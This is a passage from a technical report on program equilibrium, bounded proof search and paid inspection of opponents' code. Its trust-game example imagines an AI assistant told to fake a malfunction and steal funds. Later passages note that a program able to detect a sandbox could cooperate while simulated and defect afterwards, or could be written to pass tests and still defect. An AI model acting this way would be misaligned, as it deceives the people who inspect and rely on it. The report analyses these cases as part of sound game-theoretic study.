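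Critch proves that a threshold exists but does not compute it. The threshold depends on the formal system, especially on how many symbols the system needs to confirm one of its own proofs, as step 2 requires. Critch expects that in a well-designed system this number grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for the system they use.

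That bound is enough for the theorem, but it guarantees very little about budgets anyone could use. Even if every constant in the argument were 1, k would have to pass about 3 × 10³² before it exceeded the sixteenth power of its number of binary digits. Cooperation may well begin at a far smaller budget. Barasz and colleagues have a program that works out the results of games between players with unlimited proof searches, and Critch and colleagues pose the open problem of extending it to report how long the proofs need to be.

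The two players do not need the same budget or the same program text. Critch proves that two different programs cooperate if both budgets are above a common threshold and each program cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Each program must search a little further when its opponent's text is longer. If confirming proofs takes little computation, the extra search needs to grow only slightly faster than the length of the text. These programs therefore still cooperate if one contains an extra space, which would make two CliqueBots defect on each other. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

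The same theorem applies to two CupodBots. If there is a short enough proof that they both defect, both find it and defect, so the proof leads to the outcome it predicts. Critch and colleagues conclude that two CupodBots defect once k is large enough. With a budget too small to find any proof, two CupodBots cooperate by default and two DupocBots defect by default, so a large enough budget reverses both results.

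### Why a failed search can be hard to certify

Löb's theorem deals with programs that act because they find a proof. A program may also act because its search fails, and an opponent then has to prove that the search fails to predict the move.

Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof may not fit within the same budget. Their example, AntiBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

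Suppose there is a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against its own copy. By soundness, AntiBot defects. But AntiBot finds the proof, so it cooperates, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects against its own copy.

As shown above, AntiBot defects, but the formal system cannot prove this within k symbols, because AntiBot would find that proof and cooperate. So no general method can certify every failed search of budget k in k symbols or fewer. A longer certificate exists, which could list every string of at most k symbols and verify that none is the proof AntiBot searches for. AntiBot resembles Panigrahy and Sharan's time-limited program, but limits symbols instead of steps.

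### DupocBot against CupodTrollBot

AntiBot is designed to defeat certification, but the same difficulty arises in games between programs that do not refer to their own defeat. CupodTrollBot, also from Duclaux and colleagues, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is literally CupodBot with budget k. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

DupocBot is not CupodBot, so by soundness CupodTrollBot's search fails, and CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot at every k. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of this that is at most k symbols long. In that case, both players get 3. Otherwise, DupocBot's player gets 4 and CupodTrollBot's player gets 0.

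The short argument above assumes that the formal system is sound. DupocBot's proof has to be inside that system, which cannot simply assume its own soundness. The system can easily prove that DupocBot and CupodBot are different programs. To prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, it must also rule out a proof that they are the same. Since a system containing a contradiction can prove anything, this would show that the system has no contradiction shorter than about k symbols.

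Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot finds the proof it needs, the system can prove Con(k − O(log k)) in k + O(log² k) symbols. The O terms are small corrections, mostly for writing the number k. The underlying question is whether the system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem.

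Known bounds on the length of such proofs don't settle this question. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, traces the problem to Harvey Friedman, who proved in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least nᵋ symbols for some positive ε. For one style of proof, logicians have raised this lower bound to a constant times n/log² n. When n is a million, n/log² n is about 2,500, which must then be multiplied by the constant.

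In the other direction, Pudlák proved that some fixed power of n is always enough. This is a great improvement on checking every possible proof, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with n, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. But that power might be n or n². With a budget of a million symbols, a certificate of a few thousand would fit easily, while one of a trillion would be too long for DupocBot to use.

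The style of proof could also affect whether a proof fits within the length limit. Freund and Pakhomov mention that two common styles are polynomially equivalent, so converting a proof from one to the other lengthens it at most polynomially. Logicians can usually ignore such a difference, but it could put a proof beyond a fixed budget of k.

Certification is probably harder still if the opponent searches for proofs in a much stronger system, because the inspector would then have to prove that the stronger system has no short contradiction. Pudlák conjectures that, in general, no fixed power of n bounds the length of such proofs, but proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem. However, Freund and Pakhomov found that Peano Arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of this kind for one natural system slightly stronger than itself.

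CupodTrollBot's author could avoid the problem by comparing the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does. The revised program would make the same moves, but DupocBot could follow the short comparison to prove that the program cooperates.

### PrudentBot's second check

The difficulty of certifying failed searches also affects attempts to improve on DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn 4 instead of 3 by defecting.

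Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against an unconditional cooperator, which cooperates even with DefectBot. The original version, which has no limit on proof length, cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

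The DefectBot test requires a proof that a search fails. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can prove that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates. But Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot run this test in a stronger system, which adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. Without the stronger system, PrudentBot would not cooperate with a copy of itself.

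Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited computation exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that searches for both proofs in the same proof system, within k symbols. For large k, its results depend on whether certificates of failed searches fit within that limit.

| Opponent | Certificates do not fit | Certificates fit |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
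| Always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DupocBot | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| CupodBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A bounded PrudentBot therefore exists, but nobody has established that it cooperates with its own copy, which was the original's main attraction. Giving the DefectBot test a much larger budget than the other search might fix this. Pudlák's upper bound suggests that a budget of a fixed power of k would be large enough for the certificate, but Duclaux and colleagues analyse only the version with equal budgets.

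### DupocBot against CupodBot

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, each program's move depends on whether the other's search fails. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but they could not prove it. The programs seem to differ only in that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, but the proof checker might not treat the two words symmetrically, and a proof about one could be longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

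Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by building the symmetry into the formal system. The two moves stand for the numbers 0 and 1, but the axioms do not specify which move is which number. If we swap the moves throughout a valid proof, including in the program descriptions, we get another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

This exchange turns the statement DupocBot tries to prove, "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", into the one CupodBot tries to prove, "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". The searches therefore succeed or fail together when the budgets are equal. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which soundness rules out. Both searches must fail, so DupocBot defects and gets 4, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every k.

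DupocBot can therefore never prove within k symbols that CupodBot cooperates. Increasing k does not help, because it also extends CupodBot's search. For CupodTrollBot, by contrast, whether the proof fits is an open question.

### An error about conditional promises

Some programs, such as Critch and colleagues' DIMCID, search for a proof of a conditional statement. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues classed its game against an unconditional cooperator as an easy example, with mutual cooperation as the answer. This seems natural, since the opponent never defects.

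Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects instead. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", whatever the opponent does. DIMCID would find a proof of this conditional and defect, so "DIMCID defects" is another self-fulfilling statement. For each opponent, the bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it true once k is above some threshold. With k that large, DIMCID exploits unconditional cooperators, even though it was intended to prevent exploitation.

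The correction also resolves a question that Critch and colleagues left open. When k is large, DIMCID does not cooperate with DupocBot, so DupocBot cannot prove that it does, and the two programs defect against each other.

The cooperative counterpart, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and it does not have the same flaw. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also establish this conditional, but CIMCIC would then cooperate, contradicting the proof. Since the proof system is sound, no such short proof exists. Critch and colleagues show that CIMCIC cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot for large k. Its game against CupodBot is unresolved, but Duclaux and colleagues reduce it to two questions about proof length. Depending on the answers, both programs cooperate, both defect, or CupodBot cooperates while CIMCIC defects.

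### Which results apply to a given budget

The mistake about DIMCID shows how easily intuition fails with these programs. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, verifies every step of a proof. Their code is about 159,000 lines long, and 96,000 of those lines prove that the formal system can confirm its own proofs using polynomially bounded resources. Language models wrote most of the code, but the kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it. To check whether the theorems describe the intended game, a reader needs to examine ten definitions and the logic library they rest on.

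Lean checks proofs about DupocBot's search without carrying out the search. Each theorem about a game must state whether it holds for every k or only for sufficiently large k. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether certificates of failed searches fit within the length limit. For their population experiments, they assume the certificates do not fit, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

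| Programs | Payoffs | Budgets for which the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and a program that always defects | 1, 1 | Every k |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | 4, 0 | Every k |
| DupocBot and a program that always cooperates | 3, 3 | Above an uncomputed threshold |
| Two DupocBots | 3, 3 | Above an uncomputed threshold |
| Two CupodBots | 1, 1 | Above an uncomputed threshold |
| DIMCID and a program that always cooperates | 4, 0 | Above an uncomputed threshold |
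| DupocBot and CupodTrollBot | 3, 3 or 4, 0 | Unresolved for large k |

The results that hold for every k use soundness and the exchange of moves, so they don't require an estimate of proof length. The threshold results require a proof that fits within k, but the theorems guarantee that the proof exists without giving its length. Even for the unconditional cooperator, Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem to infer that a proof exists, rather than writing one out and counting its symbols.

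Someone who submits DupocBot with a budget of a million symbols can therefore be certain that no defector will exploit it, but the theorems do not establish whether that is enough for it to cooperate with its own copy.

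## Deciding whether to pay for an inspection

A simulation or a proof search can use up its budget without giving an answer. Suppose instead that an inspection always succeeds but costs a fixed fee. The inspecting player then needs no fallback action, but still has to decide whether the answer is worth the price. (The fee buys a complete answer or nothing. A player who can buy a few steps at a time faces a different decision.)

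Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, model this choice as a simulation game. They take an ordinary two-player game and give player 1 one extra move: pay a fee c, learn player 2's move and make the best reply to it. If player 2 makes move b, inspecting gives player 1

max over a of u₁(a, b) − c,

and player 2 gets its usual payoff from b and player 1's reply. The inspection is never wrong, and it predicts the outcome of any random choice that player 2 makes. Only player 1 can inspect. Player 2 either cannot tell whether player 1 has done so or cannot react to it.

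The value of information is the amount by which knowing player 2's move raises player 1's average payoff. If player 2 makes each move b with probability π₂(b), it equals

Σ π₂(b) × [max over a of u₁(a, b)] − max over a of [Σ π₂(b) × u₁(a, b)],

where both sums run over player 2's moves. Before the minus sign, player 1 replies to each move separately. After it, player 1 chooses a single move without knowing b. Inspecting is worthwhile if the difference is greater than c.

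In the running example, the value of information is always zero because defecting is the best reply to either move, so player 1 would defect whatever the inspection revealed. DupocBot and the ε-grounded program inspect so that they can answer cooperation with cooperation. This is not the best reply, but it gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. Simulation games exclude such replies, and Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their results. In these games, inspection can therefore help only when player 1's best reply depends on player 2's move.

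### A trust game with a fee of 7

Their main example is such a game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and can hire an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble can instruct it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and find out which instruction Bobble gave it. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

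| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice inspects, then trusts or walks out | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. If she trusted with any positive probability, Bobble would defect, and she would then do better by walking out.

With the last row, Alice and Bobble both have to randomise to do business in equilibrium. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save 7 by trusting blindly instead of inspecting, and if she always trusted blindly, Bobble could gain 125 by defecting.

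Let q be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's average payoffs are

- 25(1 − q) − 100q = 25 − 125q if she trusts blindly, and
- 25(1 − q) − 7 = 18 − 25q if she inspects.

She is willing to mix the two only if they are equal, which requires 100q = 7. Bobble therefore defects 7% of the time.

Let s be the probability that Alice inspects, and suppose she otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not she inspects. It gets 150 by defecting if she doesn't inspect and 0 if she does, for an average of 150(1 − s). These expected payoffs are equal when 1 − s = 25/150 = 1/6, so Alice trusts blindly one time in six and inspects five times in six.

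Alice's average payoff is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25 and Bobble's is 25, compared with 0 each when she walks out. Alice earns 8.75 less than she would with a reliably honest assistant. Inspection fees account for 5.83 of the shortfall. Another 1.75 comes from the profit she misses when Bobble defects, and the remaining 1.17 comes from the savings she loses when Bobble defects and she hasn't inspected, which happens in about one game in 86.

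### What changes with the fee

If the fee is c instead of 7, Bobble defects with probability c/100. Alice inspects five times in six whether the fee is 1 or 19, because the calculation of her inspection rate doesn't include the fee.

| Fee | Bobble defects | Alice inspects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
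| More than 20 | At least 20% | Never | 0 | 0 |

A lower inspection fee makes Bobble defect less often, but it doesn't make Alice inspect more often. Alice has to inspect just often enough to offset Bobble's temptation to defect, and Bobble has to defect just often enough to offset her temptation to skip the fee. If a successful betrayal paid Bobble 250 instead of 150, Alice would inspect 90% of the time, and Bobble would still defect with probability c/100.

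The value of information explains why this equilibrium ends at a fee of 20. If Alice doesn't inspect, she does best to trust Bobble if it defects less than 20% of the time and to walk out if it defects more.

| Bobble defects | Alice's best choice without inspecting | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Trust | 0 |
| 7% | Trust | 7 |
| 20% | Either | 20 |
| 72% | Walk out | 7 |
| 100% | Walk out | 0 |

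Inspection is worth most when Alice is least sure what to do, and even then it is worth only 20. If the fee is above 20, inspecting is not worthwhile at any defection rate.

Each extra 1 on the inspection fee lowers Alice's payoff by 1.25, while Bobble gets 25 at any fee below 20. Bobble therefore has a strong reason to write code that Alice can inspect for less than 20, but no reason to lower the fee further by making the code clearer.

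The option to inspect also doesn't guarantee that the two will do business. At every positive fee, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble always defects and Alice always walks out, because Alice has nothing to learn from inspecting and Bobble gains nothing by cooperating. At a fee of 7, the option removes only the walk-out equilibria in which Bobble defects less than 72% of the time, since Alice would then find cooperation often enough to justify the fee.

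### Results for other games

Very low and very high fees are the easiest to analyse. If the fee c is negative, so that player 1 is paid to inspect, player 1 always does so. Player 2 then effectively moves first and player 1 sees the move, which makes player 2 a Stackelberg leader. If c exceeds the difference between player 1's highest possible payoff and the payoff player 1 can guarantee, player 1 never inspects. In the trust game this bound is 25 − 0 = 25, which is valid but higher than the true limit of 20.

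Between the extremes, Kovařík and colleagues prove that every game behaves much like the trust game. A finite number of breakpoints divide the possible fees into intervals. As the fee moves within an interval, player 1's strategy in each equilibrium stays the same, while player 2's probabilities change linearly. Player 1's strategy stays the same because it has to keep player 2 indifferent, and player 2's payoffs do not depend on the fee. Player 2's strategy changes with the fee because it has to keep player 1 indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

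An equilibrium of the original game survives if and only if the fee is at least the value of information in that equilibrium. If player 2 does not randomise, player 1 already knows the move and the value of information is zero, so the equilibrium survives at every fee, including zero. The number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with the number of moves. This happens in a game where two people try to meet at one of n cafés, because they can randomise over any subset of the cafés and the value of information differs from subset to subset.

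The gains in the trust game extend to what Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would get more than in any equilibrium of the original game if player 2 could openly commit to a move before player 1 replied. If player 1's equally good replies always give player 2 the same payoff, every sufficiently low inspection fee creates an equilibrium with some inspection that is better for both players than any equilibrium of the original game.

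In the simplest case, player 2 mixes between the move it would have committed to and one tempting deviation. Let g be what player 2 gains by deviating if player 1 does not inspect, and l what it loses by deviating if player 1 inspects. Player 1 inspects with probability g/(g + l). In the trust game, Bobble gains 125 by deviating without an inspection and loses 25 with one, so the probability is 125/150 = 5/6.

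How hard it is to find these equilibria depends on the game. If we draw the payoffs at random and the fee is low enough, a program can list every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. But deciding whether inspection creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one is co-NP-hard in general, so probably no fast method works for every game.

### When inspection does harm

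In a zero-sum game, inspection can help only the player who does it. Suppose player 2 chooses a number from 1 to 10 and player 1 tries to guess it. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the guess is right and loses 1 to player 2 if it is wrong. Without inspection, player 1 averages −0.8 and player 2 averages 0.8. If player 1 can inspect for a fee of 0.5, player 1 does so every time and gets 0.5, while player 2 gets −1.

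The option to inspect can also hurt the player who has it, as in the following game from Kovařík and colleagues.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 does better with L than with R against either of player 1's moves. Without inspection, player 1 therefore replies with D and gets 2, while player 2 gets 1. If player 1 were certain to inspect, player 2 would play R and player 1's best reply would be U, giving player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2. With an inspection fee of 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 inspects half the time and averages 0.75. The equilibrium without inspection also remains, but it disappears if someone pays player 1 to inspect. Player 1 would be better off if player 2 knew that inspection was impossible.

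When cooperation depends on a secret, letting one player buy it can leave both worse off. Suppose player 1 proposes a joint project that would earn each player 100. Player 2 would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. Stealing them would raise player 1's payoff to 200 and leave player 2 with −10, but a wrong guess would send player 1 to prison. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so player 1 doesn't guess and the project goes ahead. If player 1 can learn the password for a small fee, player 2 refuses the project and both lose the 100 they would have earned.

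Sometimes an intermediate fee is best. Kovařík and colleagues combine the joint project with a guessing game that heavily favours player 2, let player 2 choose between them, and let either player refuse to play. If inspection is too expensive, player 2 would choose the guessing game, so player 1 refuses. If it is free, player 1 would win the guessing game and steal the profits of the joint project, so player 2 refuses. At a fee of 101, inspecting to steal an extra 100 is not worthwhile, but inspecting to avoid a bad guessing game may be. In one equilibrium at this fee, player 1 inspects about a quarter of the time and player 2 nearly always chooses the joint project. Player 1 averages close to 100 and player 2 close to 75.

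### Opponents with unpredictable randomness

An inspector can predict another program's random choices if the program generates them from a seed in its code, but not if it draws fresh random bits when the game starts. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, therefore distinguish two kinds of inspection. Pure-strategy simulation, the kind described so far, reveals the move the program will make, whereas mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each move. Against a program that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, pure-strategy simulation lets the inspector win every time, but mixed-strategy simulation is useless.

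The example here is a trust game with slightly different payoffs. If Alice trusts Bob and his program cooperates, each gets 20. If it defects, she gets −100 and he gets 100. If she walks out, both get 0. Inspecting his program costs her 2. With pure-strategy simulation, the earlier calculation gives an equilibrium in which Bob defects 2% of the time and Alice inspects 80% of the time. Alice then averages 17.6 and Bob averages 20.

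With mixed-strategy simulation, this equilibrium disappears. Suppose Bob's program cooperates with probability x. If Alice trusts it, she averages

20x − 100(1 − x) = 120x − 100,

which is positive when x is above 100/120, or about 83.3%. Bob averages 100 − 80x. If his program always cooperates, he gets 20. If he lowers x to 99%, he gets 20.8, and an inspection will not stop Alice from trusting a program that cooperates 99% of the time. The same reasoning applies at 98%, and Bob can continue down to 83.3%, where he averages 33.3 and Alice averages nothing.

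Alice recovers her fee of 2 only if x is at least 85%. But she has already paid the fee when she decides whether to trust, so she will accept any program that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. Bob therefore has no reason to cooperate often enough to cover her fee. Since inspecting can only lose her money, Alice never does it, and the players are back in the original game, where she walks out. The same argument holds for any positive fee.

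Alice would do better if she could commit in advance to rejecting any program that cooperates less than, say, 95% of the time. She can't do this in the model, because she always makes the best reply to what she has learned.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation fails in the same way whenever player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing its own and never picks a response that is worse for both players than another available one. The basic trust game is equivalent to a game of this kind, because Bob's choice matters only if Alice has trusted him.

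### How partial trust helps

The result changes if Alice can also trust Bob partially, for example by registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Bob's program cannot detect whether she trusts him fully or partially. Alice's payoffs are again listed first.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's program cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
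| Bob's program defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

After an inspection, Alice prefers full trust to partial trust if

20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x − 25(1 − x),

which simplifies to 10x ≥ 75(1 − x), or x ≥ 75/85. This is about 88.2%. (The paper prints 88.3%, with a garbled fraction.)

Bob now has a reason to stop lowering x at 88.2%, where Alice still trusts him fully and he averages 29.4. If he goes any lower, she switches to partial trust and his average falls to about 11.8. Lowering x further raises his average again, but only to 14.3 before she walks out. At 88.2%, Alice averages 5.9 before paying the fee, so an inspection can pay for itself.

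In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2% program but sometimes submits one that always defects. Alice either inspects or partially trusts him. Inspecting saves her 25 when the program always defects, so she is indifferent between the two options when Bob submits that program with probability c/25, where c is the inspection fee. With a fee of 2, Bob submits it 8% of the time and Alice inspects about 31% of the time. The table compares their average payoffs under each kind of inspection in the partial-trust game.

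| Inspection available at a fee of 2 | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Pure-strategy simulation | 17.6 | 20 |
| Mixed-strategy simulation | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Alice loses most of her gain because Bob is unpredictable, but both still do better than if she walked out. By the same calculation, the equilibrium exists as long as the fee is below about 4.8.

Partial trust helps only if it offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here Alice risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust, and 100 to gain 20 with full trust. If partial trust risked 50 to gain 10, it would be no better for her than tossing a coin between full trust and walking out, and Bob could go down to 83.3% as before. The general theorem also requires that player 2 benefit enough from full trust. Otherwise player 2 might prefer a program that defects more often and earns only partial trust.

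Both players can sometimes do better when player 1 can predict less about player 2. If player 2 generates the password for the joint project at random, mixed-strategy simulation reveals only that the password is random, so player 1 still cannot steal the profits. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues use this to construct a game in which mixed-strategy simulation, unlike pure-strategy simulation, creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

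### Leaders whose moves are costly to observe

Economists had already studied paid observation in games with a leader and a follower. Von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) shows that if the follower can see the leader's strategy for free, the leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, even if the strategy is random. But Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates this advantage. Várdy's *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004) replaced the noise with a fee for observing the leader.

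In the game with moves U, D, L and R, player 2 is the leader and would like to commit to R, which earns 2 instead of 1. But if player 1 were certain that player 2 would play R, player 1 would save the inspection fee and play U without looking. Player 2 could then switch to L and get 3. At any positive fee, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for player 2 to play L and player 1 to play D, so player 2 gains nothing from moving first.

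The leader can regain the advantage by being slightly unpredictable. In the equilibrium with a fee of 0.5, player 2 plays L a quarter of the time. This gives player 1 a reason to look, which player 1 does half the time, and player 2's payoff averages the full 2. Várdy proved that commitment loses its value in pure equilibria but that mixed equilibria restore it when the fee is low. Bobble's occasional defection does the same job in the trust game by giving Alice a reason to pay for inspections.

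Some leaders cannot use this remedy. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests in which rivals spend effort to win a prize. The leader has a single best level of effort, whatever the chance that the follower looks, and so never randomises. The follower can work out that level without paying, so moving first is worth nothing at any positive fee. In a tournament, the follower pays to see the result of the leader's effort, such as the length of a jump, which also depends on luck. Even a follower who can predict the effort learns something from the result, so the leader keeps the full advantage of moving first if the fee is low.

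These results assume that the follower is certain of the leader's strategy. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that such certainty is rare because people usually have some doubt about a rival's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Any doubt that could affect the follower's choice makes information valuable. Morgan and Várdy (2013) likewise find that commitment loses its value in many standard models of competing firms, but regains it when players are not perfectly rational.

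The objection matters for program games, because programs contain bugs. Suppose 10% of the assistants in the original trust game defect by mistake and the rest cooperate. The value of information is then 10, so with a fee of 7 Alice inspects every time. A company that chooses its instructions deliberately gets 25 by cooperating and would get 0 by defecting, so it keeps cooperating. In this equilibrium, Alice averages 0.9 × 25 − 7 = 15.5, slightly less than before. The accidental defectors give her enough reason to inspect, so no company has to defect on purpose. But the doubt must be large enough relative to the fee. If only 1% of assistants defected by mistake, another 6% would have to defect deliberately for inspection to be worth the fee.

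### When the opponent can see a missing check

Bobble defects 7% of the time in equilibrium because Alice can skip an inspection without Bobble finding out. In a program game where both sides can read the code, the opponent's program can detect a missing inspection and punish it, as Fortnow's program does.

Neither Fortnow nor Kovařík and colleagues apply this to the trust game, but the payoffs are easy to calculate. Suppose Alice and Bobble agree on two programs. Alice's program pays the fee, reads Bobble's program and trusts Bobble only if it is the agreed one. Bobble's program cooperates only if Alice's program is the agreed one, which includes the inspection. If both submit them, Alice gets 25 − 7 = 18 and Bobble gets 25. If Alice submits a program that trusts Bobble without inspecting, Bobble's program defects and she gets −100. If Bobble submits a program that defects, Alice's program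 walks out and Bobble gets 0.

Nobody defects in this equilibrium, and Alice gets 18 instead of 16.25, even though she now pays for an inspection every time. It also works at any fee up to 25, while the equilibrium with hidden inspections works only up to 20. Even if Bobble has to pay to read Alice's program, it cannot profitably skip reading it, because Alice's program would reject the altered text.

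Bobble's program must be able to read Alice's code but unable to tell when Alice is running it in a sandbox. A program that could tell would be able to cooperate while Alice simulated it and defect afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that the other party might supply false source code or change the program after sharing it. Comparing texts avoids the sandbox problem but is as fragile as CliqueBot. If Bobble's program contains one extra space, Alice pays 7 for the inspection and then walks out.

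## Deciding how many steps of reasoning to take

In a simulation game, the inspecting player gives up some payoff once and learns everything. Most computation is more gradual, since a player can give up a little payoff for a few steps of reasoning and then decide whether to continue.

Halpern and Pass describe a machine game with one player who faces this choice. Nature sets a bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The player reads as many signals about the bit as it likes and then guesses the bit. Each signal is right with probability ρ, independently of the others, and reading it lowers the player's payoff by c. A player who reads m signals gets 1 − mc for a correct guess and −mc for a wrong one.

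Suppose ρ is 0.7 and the player guesses whatever most of the signals indicate. With three signals, the guess is correct with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Average payoff at 0.05 a signal | Average payoff at 0.03 a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.687 |

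A player who has to decide in advance how many signals to read will read one if each costs 0.05 and three if each costs 0.03. Halpern and Pass use the example to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. After enough signals, reading another costs more than the player is likely to gain from it, so the player ignores the rest.

A player that can decide after each signal whether to read another does better. If it reads until one answer is two signals ahead, it guesses correctly 84.5% of the time and reads about 3.4 signals on average. Its payoff is then 0.672 at the higher cost and 0.741 at the lower one. This player stops at a fixed level of confidence, as many people do in the psychological studies that Halpern and Pass cite.

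Halpern and Pass's signals concern a fact of nature, but this report reinterprets them as partial evidence about an opponent's program. Each signal could be a quick test of the opponent's code, in a game where player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2's move. The numbers then depend on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the tests err independently. If they all fail on the same programs, five tests may be no more accurate than one. The second is that the opponent's program wasn't written to pass the tests, since the 70% accuracy applies only to such programs. An author who knows the tests can write a program that passes them and still defects, like the tournament winner that Oesterheld recalled.

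### Dividing limited time between problems

In *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, Larson and Sandholm (2000) set a deadline instead of charging for computation, so a step spent on one problem is not available for another.

In their example, two delivery companies each have their own routes to plan. The companies could save mileage by pooling their vehicles and deliveries, which creates a joint planning problem. All three problems are too hard to solve exactly, so the companies use algorithms that always have some solution ready and improve it as they run. At each step, a company can work on its own problem, the other company's or the joint one, and neither sees what the other is doing. At the deadline, one company proposes how to divide the value of its joint solution. If the other refuses, each falls back on the solution it has found to its own problem.

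Larson and Sandholm look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each company's plan is the best one from every point onward, given the other's plan and its own beliefs about what the other has computed. Those beliefs must be consistent with the plans. In *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm call an equilibrium a "deliberation equilibrium" when each player's strategy includes choosing what to compute.

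A company that knows it will receive the offer should work only on its own problem, because a better fallback raises the lowest offer it will accept and no other computation would help it.

The proposer's choice depends on whether it can predict how fast the algorithms improve. Suppose it can, and the other company's fallback will be worth 40. If the proposer spends all its time on the joint problem, the solution will be worth 110, so it can offer 40 and keep 70. If it spends all its time on its own problem, the solution will be worth 50, so it works on the joint problem. If the joint solution would be worth only 85, the proposer would keep 45, so it would work on its own problem and let the talks fail. With a known deadline, it has no reason to split its time, and it never needs to work on the other company's problem because it already knows what the fallback will be worth.

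That changes when progress is uncertain. Suppose the other company's fallback is equally likely to be 20 or 60, the joint solution will be worth 100, and the proposer's own fallback is 30. Offering 60 leaves the proposer with 40. Offering 20 succeeds half the time, so the proposer averages (80 + 30)/2 = 55. If one step of work on the other company's problem would reveal its fallback, the proposer could offer exactly that amount and average (80 + 40)/2 = 60. The step is worth taking if it reduces the value of the joint solution by less than 5. An inspector with a step budget faces the same trade-off whenever it has other uses for its steps.

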